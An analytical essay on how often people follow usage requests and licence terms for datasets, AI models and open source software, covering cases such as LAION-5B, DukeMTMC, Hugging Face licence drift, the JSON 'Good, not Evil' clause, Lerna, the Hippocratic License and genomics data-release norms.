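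LAION-5B, an enormous list of links to captioned images on the web, came with a gentler request. It was released for research in 2022, but developers have used it to train commercial image generators. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) cites it as an example of people using public data without regard to what its creators intended.

Commercial use doesn't by itself show that a company ignored LAION's advice. LAION advised against "any applications in deployed systems" "without carefully investigating behavior and possible biases". This applied to commercial and non-commercial systems alike, so a company that carefully investigated its model before selling it would have followed the advice. To tell whether a company did, we would need to know what it checked before launch and whether it was careful enough, and LAION didn't define "carefully".

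LAION took the dataset down in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material among the linked images. In August 2024 it released a version without the detected links, but neither step could change models already trained on the original dataset.

The terms of access for ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, allow only non-commercial research and education. Yet Keras and PyTorch, two free toolkits for building AI systems, come with models trained on ImageNet, and their licences permit commercial use. A company that trained its own model on ImageNet for a product would fairly clearly break the terms. If it downloads a ready-trained model instead, it gets much the same benefit and may break no rules, because it never agreed to ImageNet's terms.

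Peng and colleagues found 14 online discussions about whether models trained on non-commercial datasets can be used commercially. One person replied that more or less everyone assumes data licences don't apply to models, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". Another suspected that many people sell such models without caring about the law, and pointed out that it isn't easy to prove what a finished product was trained on. A PyTorch representative called the question "a subjective matter of comfort". People who use these models may not even see the restriction, since only three of 21 online repositories of models trained on MS-Celeb-1M repeated its non-commercial condition.

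Peng and colleagues rightly call this evidence tentative and anecdotal, since fourteen discussions can't show how many companies use data with non-commercial licences. But some developers worried enough about the licence to ask. A developer who got a discouraging answer and used something else would have left no product built on that data for anyone to find, so the licences may have more effect than the discussions suggest.

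Companies may find it expensive to comply with dataset licences. Rajbahadur, Tuck and colleagues (2021), in *Can I use this publicly available dataset to build commercial AI software?*, tested a method of checking licences with two product groups at Huawei. For five of the six common datasets they checked, commercial use risked violating a licence. A company that avoided those five would have to buy or collect replacements that a rival ignoring the licences wouldn't need.

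Advertisements occasionally provide evidence of how people treat a dataset's usage requests. In 2019 the website for Labeled Faces in the Wild gained a disclaimer that nobody should use the dataset to conclude that a system is suitable for any commercial purpose. The dataset was then 12 years old and had no licence, so the disclaimer was only a request. Peng and colleagues found four commercial systems whose sellers advertised the systems' scores on the dataset, one claiming 99.88% accuracy. A customer could easily conclude from such a score that the system is suitable for commercial use, which is the inference the disclaimer warns against. But advertising a score isn't quite the same as claiming that the product is fit for sale, and the researchers weren't sure that the disclaimer was meant to discourage such advertising.

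Academics can also ignore limits on purpose. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* describes a collection of face images on Kaggle, a data-sharing site, whose creator said they were for educational purposes. Researchers used the images, which included Sylvester Stallone as Rambo, to train a system for detecting strokes and published the result in *Scientific Reports*. The journal later attached a warning about the data's reliability, which would have been a problem regardless of the creator's request.

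### Who gets the credit

A request for credit can also be not legally binding. Dryad, a repository for the data behind scientific papers, releases its datasets under CC0, a legal tool creators use to waive their copyright. Using the data without citing it breaks no licence, although other scientists may consider it bad manners. Even a licence that requires attribution may not oblige someone who only analyses the data to give credit. DukeMTMC's licence, for instance, required attribution from people who shared or adapted the dataset, but reporting results in a paper involves neither.

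DukeMTMC-ReID consists of images cropped from DukeMTMC, a dataset of video filmed on a university campus. Peng and colleagues identified 142 papers that used DukeMTMC-ReID. The citations in these papers give a rough idea of who receives credit: 50 cited both datasets, 29 cited only the original and 63 cited only the derived one. In total, 56% cited the original and 80% cited the derived one.

These figures leave out papers that used the data but cited neither team, because the researchers found papers by searching for citations. Calculating a citation rate requires a list of users that doesn't depend on citations. The Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), which collects records of plant and animal sightings, gives each download a permanent identifier and asks users to cite it. Download records provide a starting point, but many people download data and never publish anything, so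 dividing citations by downloads would greatly understate how often people who publish with the data cite it.

Researchers who want to give credit don't always cite datasets in a way that lets readers identify or find them. None of the 38 datasets in the study by Peng and colleagues had a permanent identifier. Only six of 60 papers they checked told readers where to find the data, and in 42 of 446 cases they couldn't establish exactly which dataset a paper had used, or whether it had used one at all. Creators add to the confusion too, as when the makers of one aligned version of Labeled Faces in the Wild suggested three different papers that users might cite.

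People who reuse a dataset can't credit its creator if they don't know who made it. Retraction Watch reports that two researchers found 124 papers built on two Kaggle datasets about stroke and diabetes, neither with a documented origin. Several papers still gave conflicting origins for the stroke data. Two papers attributed the data to clinics in Bangladesh, while others attributed it to the World Health Organization or the consultancy McKinsey.

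### Cost, visibility and the missing comparison

The three requests differ in what they cost the user and in how easily other people can spot a breach.

| Request | Cost of following it | Who can see a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Stop using the data | Losing comparisons with earlier work, and perhaps repeating experiments | Readers and referees, if the paper names the dataset |
| Don't use it commercially | Buying or collecting other data, or giving up a product | Usually only the company |
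| Credit the source | A line in the list of references | The creators, if they recognise their own data |

Researchers used withdrawn data openly. In an earlier blog post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, Peng and colleagues counted 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data after its removal, many of them at the field's most prestigious conferences. Being seen deters people only if someone who sees the breach is likely to object, and referees had read these papers and accepted them.

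Open use of a dataset can even encourage others to use it. When critics challenged a paper based on the Kaggle data, one of its authors listed 25 other articles that had used the same data as proof that the field accepted it. The journal retracted the paper because its authors couldn't show where the data had come from.

None of these studies has a proper comparison group. Without the withdrawal, use of DukeMTMC might still have fallen after 2019 as newer datasets appeared, or it might have grown with the field. Most researchers who cite a dataset would probably have done so without being asked, because they cite everything else they use. For commercial restrictions, even the compliance rate is unknown, since companies rarely disclose their training data.

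The closest thing to a comparison is between Tiny Images, whose creators asked people to stop using it, and MS-Celeb-1M, whose creators didn't. Even a careful count of later papers using each dataset would not show how much the request mattered. Researchers who need miscellaneous pictures can switch collections fairly easily, but those who work on face recognition want the same photographs that earlier researchers used. If more people gave up Tiny Images, it might be because it was easier to replace.

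## Do usage terms survive when software, data and models are copied and repackaged?

Usage terms usually don't survive copying and repackaging. Many people get a dataset or model from someone who has copied it, altered it or built something on it, and the original terms have often disappeared by then. A request can't influence people who never see it. But a missing licence or notice doesn't show that anyone used the work in a way the terms forbade, and some people who left one out had no duty to include it.

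### One condition, four chances to lose it

Suppose a university releases a set of captioned photographs and forbids commercial use. A student reposts the photographs on Hugging Face and leaves the licence field blank. A company trains an image model on the student's copy and, seeing no restriction, releases the model under Apache 2.0. A hobbyist fine-tunes that model (trains it further on new pictures) and publishes the result with a two-line model card. A programmer sells an app that uses the hobbyist's version. The programmer could follow all the terms they can see and still do what the university forbade.

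Binding licence conditions disappear in much the same way. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, traced licences along 232,270 chains, each from a dataset to a model trained on it to an application that uses the model. They found 89 models trained on wukong100m, whose licence prohibits commercial use, and none of those models' licences included that restriction. At the application stage, ai-gradio loads SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a language model under a non-commercial licence. The application has no recognisable licence of its own, so a business would find no notice of the restriction in it.

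Where every licence in a chain was known, permissive licences lasted from dataset to application 95.1% of the time, while each kind of licence with stricter conditions lasted less than 7% of the time. Most applications on GitHub, the main site for sharing software code, have a permissive licence anyway, so a programmer who never looked at the dataset's licence would usually match it by chance. The 95.1% therefore doesn't show that developers took care to preserve permissive terms. The makers of those 89 models may also have broken no rule, because it is unclear whether data licences cover models.

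### What hosting sites leave out

A dataset's usage terms often disappear before anyone trains a model on it. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced 1,858 text datasets back to their creators through papers, code and web pages, and recorded the licence each creator had chosen. It then checked whether three popular sites showed those licences. The licence was missing for 72% of the datasets on GitHub, 69% on Hugging Face and 70% on Papers with Code, which listed research papers alongside their code and data.

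The published version, *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari and Chen, 2024), summarises these results as more than 70% of licences missing and more than 50% wrong. The second figure appears to count missing licences as errors. Papers with Code had the wrong category for 46% of all datasets, but for only about 14% of those where it showed a licence. On Hugging Face, 54% of the licences shown were in the wrong category, but in over half of those cases the auditors had found no licence from the creator to compare with.

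The auditors classed 432 datasets as non-commercial or academic-only. Hugging Face listed 93 of them as restricted, gave no licence for 217, and listed the other 122 as open to commercial use. The auditors thought the wrong labels often came from contributors who had mistaken the licence on a project's code for the licence on its data.

Some of the 432 restrictions are debatable, however. The auditors counted OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence, and those terms made up 12.3% of all the licences they recorded. The terms forbid using the output of OpenAI's models to build competing models, but someone who downloads a dataset of ChatGPT's answers from a third party may never have agreed to those terms.

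*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study of nearly 4,000 datasets, found the same problem. Non-commercial licences covered 25% of the text datasets, 33% of the speech datasets and 32% of the video datasets. But measured by quantity, 99.8% of the text, 78% of the speech and 99% of the video had restrictions on at least one source. The paper attributes this gap to repeated repackaging and relicensing by people who didn't pass on the documentation.

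These percentages are so high partly because they count the source website's terms as restrictions. About 70% of the speech and video came from YouTube, whose terms forbid outsiders from crawling the site. That rule is aimed at whoever collected the videos, and it isn't clear that it binds a researcher who downloads the finished dataset. Longpre and colleagues leave the legal question open, but they show that someone reading only the dataset's licence wouldn't learn about the source's terms.

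### Fine-tuned copies

A fine-tuned model is an altered version of the original weights, so the original licence applies to it more clearly than a dataset's licence applies to a model trained on it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) compared 320,065 fine-tuned models on Hugging Face with the models they came from, and found that the licence had changed in 15% of cases. Most changes were to looser terms. Models under Google's older Gemma terms most often changed to the permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT licences, although the Gemma terms required anyone passing on a modified version to include a copy of those terms.

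The rate of change could be much higher than 15% among models with usage restrictions, because over 60% of the licences that Hugging Face models declare are Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such restrictions to lose.

A request written in ordinary prose is more likely to be lost than a licence. Laufer and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model's card was on average about half as long as the original model's, and that about 30% of such cards contained a phrase showing that software had generated them. They didn't count how many usage requests disappeared, and a short card can still link to the original. But someone who fine-tunes Ai2's Olmo model and correctly labels the result Apache 2.0 can leave out the sentence about "research and educational use" without breaking the licence, and users can't tell from the label that the sentence ever existed.

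Sometimes a repackaged release omits the terms of both the model and the data it was built from. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes Central Kurdish speech models that researchers had fine-tuned from F5-TTS. The F5-TTS code has an MIT licence, but the model's weights are for non-commercial use only. The owners of the Kurdish audiobooks used for training had also ruled out derivative works. Neither the model card nor the dataset card mentioned these limits.

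### What applications keep

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) examined whether a model's terms reach the software built on it. To find that software, they searched GitHub for the full names of 9,112 popular models. They analysed the Python files they found to confirm that each program loaded the model and didn't just mention it in a comment. They then compared the model's licence with the licences in the application's files.

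Of 362,424 links between a model and an application, 35.5% broke the study's compatibility rules, nearly always because the model had restrictions and the application's licence had none. Non-commercial terms survived in 6.7% of cases. Licences with behavioural-use clauses, which forbid particular uses such as surveillance, survived in 0.4%.

The 35.5% violation rate depends heavily on one rule. The study required an application to include the terms of any AI-specific licence on its model, even if the programmer's own code had a different licence. Under a set of rules from the European Commission, the rate was 3.2%, and under rules from an earlier academic study it was 1.1%. The researchers fairly reply that older rules ignore AI licences. But 85% of the violations involved an AI-specific licence on the model and a permissive one on the application, and without them the rate would be about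 5%.

The same group's next audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), examined permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which require much less. Anyone passing a work on mainly has to include the licence text and copyright notice, which takes a minute or two. The audit covered 124,278 chains involving 3,338 datasets, 6,664 models and 28,516 applications. The group linked datasets to models through the training data that developers had declared on Hugging Face, and models to applications through a code search like the earlier one.

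They then took the 28,724 chains with permissive labels at all three stages and looked for the licence documents themselves.

| | Full licence text | Notice naming a copyright holder | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

Anyone can look up the text of Apache 2.0 if it's missing, but a programmer can't reproduce a copyright notice naming the holder if the model's developer never wrote one.

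The audit therefore limited its test of whether notices lasted to cases where the dataset or model had supplied everything. Models kept the dataset's notice in 16 of 58 cases, or 28%. Applications kept the model's notice in 121 of 2,104 cases, or 5.75%. The search matched only the notice's exact wording, ignoring punctuation and capitals, so an application that credited the model in different words counted as a failure.

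More seriously, many of these applications' developers may not have been required to include a notice. The duty falls on people who pass on a copy of the work. The audit identified applications by code that loads a model, and such code often downloads the weights from Hugging Face to the user's computer. In that case, the developer distributes the model's name but no copy of the model. Jewitt and colleagues treat models as software components whose notices should accompany the application, which makes sense when the application includes the weights, but they don't report how often it did. The 5.75% is therefore a poor guide to how many developers broke a licence, though it does show how rarely an application's files include the model's notice.

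All these chains also involve models that declare their training data, which only 7.1% of Hugging Face models do. Developers who disclose their data may also be more careful about licences, in which case the results for other models would be worse.

### A lost notice is not a forbidden use

StarCoder, a model that writes computer code, has a licence with behavioural-use clauses, which forbid uses such as surveillance. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt and colleagues found 321 applications that used StarCoder and had a known licence, and 314 of them had dropped this kind of licence. Their developers may still have followed the terms, since most people who want help writing code have no wish to do anything the licence forbids. A developer could also copy the whole licence into an application and then break it.

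The loss does limit how much a request can achieve. If a request would change the behaviour of one in three people who read it, but only six users in 100 see it, it changes the behaviour of only two users in 100. People can also learn about a request in other ways. The researchers who gave up Tiny Images evidently knew that its creators had withdrawn it. But Tiny Images was a well-known dataset in a small research community, and a line on an ordinary model's card won't get the same attention.

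Licence notices should be more likely than mere requests to survive copying, because they have standard wording, usually carry some legal force and take almost no effort to keep. If people lose even these notices, a developer shouldn't expect them to pass on an optional sentence about intended use.

### Carelessness or choice?

*AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied 908,449 related models on Hugging Face and distinguished two ways a licence can be lost when someone publishes a new version of a model. The publisher can leave the licence field blank or replace a restrictive licence with a permissive one. The results differ between adapters (small add-ons that change how a model behaves), quantised models (compressed copies) and merged models (which combine the weights of several others).

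| Type of new version | Originals with no licence | New versions with no licence | Restrictive licence replaced by a permissive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 4.49% | 56.67% | 1.59% |
| Fine-tuned | 10.22% | 25.92% | 8.05% |
| Quantised | 21.96% | 29.73% | 4.06% |
| Merged | 35.86% | 62.50% | 3.03% |

Most of the missing licences seem to result from carelessness. Licences also disappeared from versions of Apache 2.0 models, whose developers had no restriction to escape. Large organisations are careless with their own work too, although they have nothing to gain by omitting their own names. Jewitt and colleagues examined 462 permissively labelled datasets and models from 15 of the most-followed organisations on Hugging Face and found that only seven had both the licence text and a copyright notice. Three of those seven came from Ai2.

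Website design probably helps explain why 91.9% of the applications in the audit had the full licence text when so few models did. GitHub projects conventionally include a separate licence file, whereas Hugging Face asks for a label on the model card.

To replace a licence, a developer has to choose a new one. Han and colleagues suggest that people who have put money and private data into fine-tuning wrongly believe the result is entirely theirs. Laufer and colleagues think that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of being sued. Random slips wouldn't produce a one-way drift towards looser terms, but the drift doesn't prove defiance, because a programmer who chooses the MIT licence for every project out of habit would produce the same pattern.

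None of these studies asked developers why they dropped the terms. The rise in missing licences is more than 30 times the rate of replacement for adapters and about twice the rate for fine-tuned models. Carelessness therefore probably explains most of the loss, although someone who dislikes a restriction can also leave the licence field blank on purpose.

Many developers also had little to gain from ignoring the terms. In the 2025 study, Jewitt and colleagues found that developers could have resolved 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications by choosing a different licence for the application, while keeping the model. Deliberate disregard is most likely with non-commercial conditions, because a company selling a product can't satisfy them by changing the product's licence. It would have to find another model or give up the sale.

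## What have ethics clauses in open source software achieved?

Software projects have lost some of their most careful users because of ethics clauses, and there is no good evidence that the clauses have stopped anyone from doing harm. An ethics clause is a licence term that forbids uses the author considers wrong. Programmers have been attaching them to otherwise free software since at least 2002, longer than AI models have had usage conditions. Most of the evidence comes from mailing lists, changelogs and essays by the people involved, which show who objected to a clause but not how people used the software in private.

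### Why an open source author can only ask

Two definitions determine which software counts as free or open source. The Free Software Foundation (FSF) requires that anyone be allowed to run a program for any purpose. The Open Source Definition forbids licences from discriminating against any person, group or field of endeavour. This rule protects even fields that people generally consider harmful, as the Organization for Ethical Source, which campaigns for ethics clauses, acknowledges on its website. A licence that lets everyone except arms makers use a program is therefore not open source. RAIL licences, which put similar clauses on AI models, are not open source for the same reason.

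The practical argument for the rule is that programs contain components by many authors. If each author could forbid different uses, anyone who combined the components or received the result would have to obey every restriction. OpenStack, a free system for running cloud services, faced this problem in 2014 with a code-checking tool that had an ethics clause. When someone pointed out that the tool's author gave exemptions to organisations that asked, Dopieralski (2014) replied in *Javascript linter* that an exemption wasn't enough, because the clause was incompatible with OpenStack's own licence.

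Both definitions apply only to licence terms, not to requests made elsewhere. An author can write "please don't use this for surveillance" in a program's documentation and still call the program open source, because users are free to ignore the request.

The GNU project's main licence, the General Public License (GPL), likewise allows developers to request citations but not to require them. The developers of the program OpenMPS had added a citation requirement to version 3 of the GPL, and someone asked whether Debian, a volunteer-run operating system, could include the program. Armstrong (2014), in *Citation requirements*, answered that section 7 of the GPL doesn't allow such a restriction and lets anyone who receives the program remove it. He advised the developers to make it a suggestion, and thought scientific papers would cite the program anyway.

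### The GNU Parallel citation notice

GNU Parallel, a GPL program that runs many commands at once, displays a notice about citing it in scientific work. Some users have found it hard to tell whether this is a request. In *Citation requirement and the GPL*, Jefferson (2016) read the notice as requiring scientists to cite the program or pay, and asked how that fitted with the GPL. He suggested that the notice should say "please consider citing" if users were free to ignore it.

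People were still arguing about the wording five years later. In Debian's *Removal of upstream "--will-cite" functionality has been reverted* (2021), a developer complained that the notice "almost requires citation". Someone defending it replied that this meant the developer agreed it didn't require citation. Both sides accepted that citation wasn't legally required, but they disagreed about whether a request should look so much like a condition.

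Debian removed the notice from its copy in December 2018, and again in August 2021 after a newer version had brought it back. In 2022 its maintainers noticed new comments in the program's code, warning that anyone who deleted certain lines agreed to be listed in a "public hall of shame". They kept the notice out, reasoning that the comments couldn't override the GPL's permission to modify the code.

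Debian's users therefore get the program without the notice. If scientists who installed it from Debian cited it less often than similar scientists who got it elsewhere, the notice would probably be the reason. Nobody seems to have checked, and scientists rarely report in their papers where they got a program.

### "Good, not Evil"

The best-known ethics clause may have begun as a joke. In late 2002, Douglas Crockford, who popularised the data format JSON, was choosing a licence for his code. He liked the short, permissive MIT licence and added one sentence to it: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." In a talk that the GitHub user eduncan911 transcribed, he recalled that the United States had just begun its war on terror and that he wanted to do his part against "the evildoers".

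Crockford said that about once a year someone wrote to him refusing to use the software until he changed the licence. Some wanted the right to do evil on principle, while others worried that somebody else might consider their work evil. Lawyers from IBM also wrote every year. They were fairly sure that IBM wouldn't use the code for evil but couldn't vouch for its customers, so he gave permission for "IBM, its customers, partners, and minions, to use JSLint for evil".

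Other organisations couldn't solve the problem with a letter. Fontana reports in *Seven Notable Legal Developments In Open Source In 2016* that the FSF classed the licence as non-free and argued that nobody could presume the clause was unenforceable. The Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many widely used free programs, had accepted the licence for years. In October 2016 one of its members, Ted Dunning, complained that the licence was "substantially hindering downstream adoption" of Apache software. Apache then banned new uses of code under the licence and gave some projects already using it several months to replace it.

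It is unclear how many users Apache had been losing. Jagielski (2016) announced the ban on the JSON licence in *JSON License and Apache Projects*, but admitted that there had been no real "outcry", especially from end users. He said he banned it because it wasn't an approved open source licence.

The clause probably did more damage to JSHint, a tool that checks JavaScript code for mistakes and contained some of Crockford's code. Pennisi gives a maintainer's account in *JSHint: Watching the Ship Sink*. Debian and Fedora, another free operating system, each decided they couldn't include JSHint. WordPress, the website-building software, replaced it within weeks of learning about the clause. Pennisi argues that JSHint lost potential contributors along with these users, which delayed new features and drove away people who had never thought about licences. In 2020 JSHint still had roughly half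 a million downloads a week, the same as in 2015, while downloads of ESLint, a fully open source rival, had grown enormously.

That comparison can't isolate the effect of the clause, as Pennisi more or less concedes. JSHint took over a year to support a popular new JavaScript feature, but the feature would have been difficult to implement under any licence. Pennisi had also avoided drastic changes because he wanted as many existing users as possible to receive the relicensed version.

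JSHint's maintainers took seven years to remove the clause. They considered it unenforceable and could have deleted it without explanation, but Pennisi writes in the 2020 announcement, *You May Finally Use JSHint for Evil*, that this would have gone against both Crockford's wishes and their own principles. They asked more than 200 contributors for permission, and when that failed they had volunteers rewrite the code without seeing the original. The maintainers went to great effort to comply with a term they didn't expect anyone to enforce, but they were respecting the licence itself and had no plans to do evil that the clause could have prevented.

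Many other programmers kept using Crockford's code. Roque (2023), in *JSON license*, found 67 plugins for Jenkins, a program that automates software testing, that depended directly on versions with the clause. Jenkins requires its plugins to be free software, but Roque could find no earlier discussion of the problem on its mailing list. Only seven of the 67 had more than 1,000 installations. This is probably another case of people not reading a licence, since almost none of them can have intended the evil uses that the clause forbids.

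By then Crockford had dropped the clause, putting the JSON code in the public domain in 2022. In a GitHub discussion, the maintainer of a library meant to help Apache projects replace the old code still objected that Crockford seemed to treat licensing as a lark and wasn't a reliable source.

### Lerna's ban on immigration contractors

In August 2018 Jamie Kyle changed the licence of Lerna, a tool for managing large JavaScript projects, to bar organisations that worked with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Kyle first got some of the project's other lead developers to agree. Unlike the clause against "Evil", which could mean almost anything, the new licence named the organisations it barred. Vice's *Open Source Devs Reverse Decision to Block ICE Contractors From Using Software* reports that it listed 16, including Microsoft, Amazon, Palantir and Johns Hopkins University.

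One of those developers reversed the change a day later. In an apology reproduced in Changelog's *Lerna license change, a follow up*, he called the clause unenforceable and its impact "almost 100% negative". He wrote that it had led only to sniping and drama, with no appreciable progress towards its goal.

The ban was also legally weak. In *Open Source Project Closes as a Political Protest on Immigration, then Re-Opens*, Meeker (2018) noted that the ban purported to set terms on behalf of all Lerna's contributors, and that contributors couldn't use copyright to withdraw code they had already released under the MIT licence. Microsoft could therefore have kept using the previous version indefinitely.

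Lerna shows that an ethics clause can divide a project's maintainers. The case leaves open whether the 16 organisations would have complied, because the clause lasted only about a day. A large company would need longer than that to find out which of its teams used Lerna, let alone replace it.

### The Hippocratic License

The Hippocratic License has lasted much longer. Coraline Ada Ehmke, a software developer, created it and founded the Organization for Ethical Source in 2020. Version 3.0, released in 2021, bases its list of forbidden conduct on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and other international agreements. Authors can add modules on subjects such as labour rights. The organisation acknowledges that the licence breaks the Open Source Definition, and says it can't be certain the licence is enforceable until a court has ruled on it.

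The Turing Way's *‘Ethical Source’*, part of a handbook on research practice, describes adoption of licences with ethics clauses as relatively limited. The Hippocratic License's website claimed that "hundreds of projects" used it, according to a post on CleverLibre, a social media site. Many of these projects are small, but VCR and react-leaflet are not. *Hippocratic License 2.1*, a page on the software index Libraries.io, ranks them as the packages under that version that other software depends on most. VCR records a program's web requests so that programmers can replay them in tests, and react-leaflet puts maps on web pages.

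VCR adopted the licence in February 2020. A developer of fundraising software for nonprofits recalled panicking at the news, afraid of wasting weeks removing VCR and of having to tell customers that a stranger had judged them insufficiently ethical (The Mail Archive, 2020). A developer concluded that Debian would have to remove the package (Debian's *ruby-vcr*, 2021), but Debian instead returned to version 5.0.0, the last under a free licence. The clause therefore no longer applied to the copy Debian's users had.

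Some companies and projects have also rejected react-leaflet. In Optimizely's *Whitelisting the Hippocratic License for Third Party NPM Packages* (2024), a developer complains that the company's web platform wouldn't install anything under the licence. Urban Intelligence Platform's *Special License Notes* says the platform replaced react-leaflet in December 2025 so that all its web interface code would have MIT-compatible licences.

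Most users don't seem to have stopped using the packages. Snyk's *react-leaflet vulnerabilities* lists about 892,100 downloads a week for that package. RubyGems' *vcr 6.3.1* shows 14.8 million downloads for that version of VCR alone, released more than four years after the licence changed. Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so these figures greatly overstate the number of people, and either package might have been more popular without the clause. Still, downloads this high make a mass departure unlikely.

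Some users may not know which terms apply. RubyGems lists VCR 6.3.1 under both the Hippocratic License and MIT, without making clear whether users can choose between them. Animate.css, a collection of web animations, was under the Hippocratic License in its code repository but still under MIT on npm, the main site for JavaScript packages. In the GitHub thread *The license on NPM is still listed as MIT*, a user whose work allowed only MIT-licensed code complained about the mismatch, and a maintainer told them to feel free to use the npm version. Anyone who wanted to avoid the ethics clause could also use that version.

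### Rules inside a deepfake project

A project can also set ethical rules for its own community without changing its licence. Widder and colleagues (2022) interviewed people who worked on an open source program for making deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of real people. According to the summary in *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025), the community knew about the ethical problems, but the project was harder to govern because strict rules could lead people to copy it and continue without supervision. The developers also struggled to reconcile open source principles with acting ethically.

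The maintainers of a project like this have some control over people who want their help, because they can refuse to answer questions or accept code. They lose that control over anyone who takes a copy and leaves. Strict rules could therefore be counterproductive if they push out people whom the community might otherwise have restrained. This evidence comes from interviews, however, so it shows what developers believed about later users, not how often anyone made a copy to escape the rules.

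### Do the intended targets carry on?

These cases suggest that ethics clauses drive away cautious organisations but don't stop the people they are aimed at. The effect on cautious organisations is well supported, though the public record probably exaggerates it, because Debian and Apache discuss licences in public, whereas a company that doesn't care about a clause has no reason to write about it.

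Cautious organisations that stopped using software with an ethics clause mostly did so because the clause was in the licence, not because they wanted to do what it forbade. Debian's rules would exclude a program whose licence banned torture. If Crockford had put his sentence in the documentation as a request, Debian and Apache could have kept his code. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2020) also warned that investors or buyers who found a licence with an ethics clause in a company's software might ask the company to replace the component, delaying the deal.

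There is much less evidence that the intended targets keep using the software. Crockford's clause had no identifiable targets, Lerna's lasted a day, and none of the accounts of the Hippocratic License describes a human rights abuser ignoring it. The targets may even be among the cautious organisations. IBM asked for permission, and lawyers at Microsoft and Amazon could well have told the companies' engineers to stop using Lerna if the ban had lasted.

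But a company can comply fully with Lerna's licence and still keep its contract with ICE. It can use an older version, switch to a rival tool or write its own. The licence would then have no effect on the conduct it was meant to stop. A draft of the Organization for Ethical Source's *The Hippocratic License* concedes that the licence can't prevent abuses outright and can only "create friction" and make a contractor's work more expensive.

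### What supporters say in reply

Supporters of ethics clauses judge them by more than whether they stop abuses. A clause is also a public statement that programmers share responsibility for how people use their work. That statement may attract like-minded contributors and give employees something to point to when they object to a contract.

Lerna's ban got attention, and Vice covered both the ban and its reversal. But employees were already protesting without a licence clause. Vice's *Major Open Source Project Revokes Access to Companies That Work With ICE* reports that more than 100 Microsoft employees had signed a letter against the company's $19.4 million contract with ICE, and that Amazon had seen a similar protest. The clause might have strengthened the employees' case with Microsoft's lawyers, but it was withdrawn before anyone could try using it that way.

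The evidence on contributors is no better. VCR was still publishing new versions years after adopting the Hippocratic License, so the clause didn't end the project, but that doesn't show that it attracted contributors. Pennisi's account of JSHint suggests that its clause deterred them, though he admits the case is complicated. A fair test would compare how many new contributors joined similar projects before and after some of them adopted a clause.

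Supporters also note that people once had similar doubts about the GPL, which became one of the most important free software licences. In *Ethical source-available licenses challenge open source*, Villa thought this comparison was perhaps partly justified and expected at least some ethical licences to gain a foothold despite "expert scorn".

Breaches of the GPL are easier to detect than breaches of ethics clauses, though. The GPL's main requirements apply when someone distributes a program, so other people can get the product and check it. Fontana mentions that the developer Harald Welte won a series of GPL lawsuits in Germany. But a breach of an ethics clause usually happens inside the organisation using the software, where the software's author can't see it.

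To deal with this, version 3.0 of the Hippocratic License aims to let victims of human rights abuses sue the abuser themselves, as Corporate Accountability Lab's *Advancing Ethical Licensing and the Launch of Hippocratic License 3.0* (2021) explains. Unlike a distant programmer, victims know that someone has harmed them, but they would still have to discover that the abuser was using a program under this licence. They would also need to pay for the case, because the Lab, which helped to write the licence and gives developers free advice about it, doesn't offer to take anyone to court.

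## Do researchers follow codes of conduct that nobody polices?

Researchers follow some codes that nobody polices. The evidence shows that breaches happen, but it is less clear how common they are. For years geneticists followed a custom of letting colleagues publish first, but there is no good count of how often people broke it. At a large machine learning conference in 2026, hundreds of reviewers used AI after agreeing not to.

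A research code of conduct has a better chance of being followed than most of the requests described so far, because the researchers who write it are addressing colleagues, some of whom will later review their papers or want their data, while a programmer who adds an ethics clause to free software is mostly addressing strangers.

### The bargain over unpublished genomes

Scientists usually release data only when they publish their findings. In 1996, at a meeting in Bermuda, the leaders of the effort to read human DNA agreed to put new sequences in public databases within 24 hours. In *Bermuda's Legacy*, a history of data-release policies, Contreras (2010) credits that agreement with making early release the norm in genomics.

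Early release was risky for the people who produced the data, because somebody else could publish the first analysis. In 2000 the US National Human Genome Research Institute, a major funder, prohibited users from doing this. Three years later, producers and users met in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, and recommended replacing the prohibition with a request. No formal rule would stop users from publishing, but they would be asked to respect the producers' interest in publishing first. *Centralization, Fragmentation, and Replication in the Genomic Data Commons* (2017) calls this "hortatory language"; lawyers call such language in a will "precatory". *The Bermuda Triangle*, another history of the subject, attributes the meeting partly to the company Celera's use of the public project's data and partly to disputes over the fair use of sequences in journals.

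The bargain was easier to enforce against data producers than against data users. Funding agencies could make quick release a condition of their grants, so producers who held back their data risked losing money, while users who published too soon mainly risked angering their colleagues.

In 2009 a meeting in Toronto extended the bargain to other large biomedical datasets, and suggested that the producers' protected period should ideally end within a year. Some projects then made precise requests. ENCODE, which catalogues the working parts of the human genome, asked users to leave the first genome-wide analysis of each dataset to its producers for nine months. *A User's Guide to the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements (ENCODE)* explains that anyone could publish on one or a few places in the genome immediately, without asking, and that the website showed when each dataset's nine months ended. Users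 could therefore tell whether they were complying, which was harder with LAION's advice to investigate a system "carefully".

In *Open science and community norms*, Joly, Dove and colleagues (2012) found that 25% of the 53 genomics projects they examined had a policy of delaying publication by users, usually for nine to 12 months.

### Two embargoed genomes out of 103

Joly and colleagues asked what happens if users ignore such a publication delay, but did not answer the question. Compliance is hard to count because a researcher who holds back a paper for nine months leaves no public sign of it.

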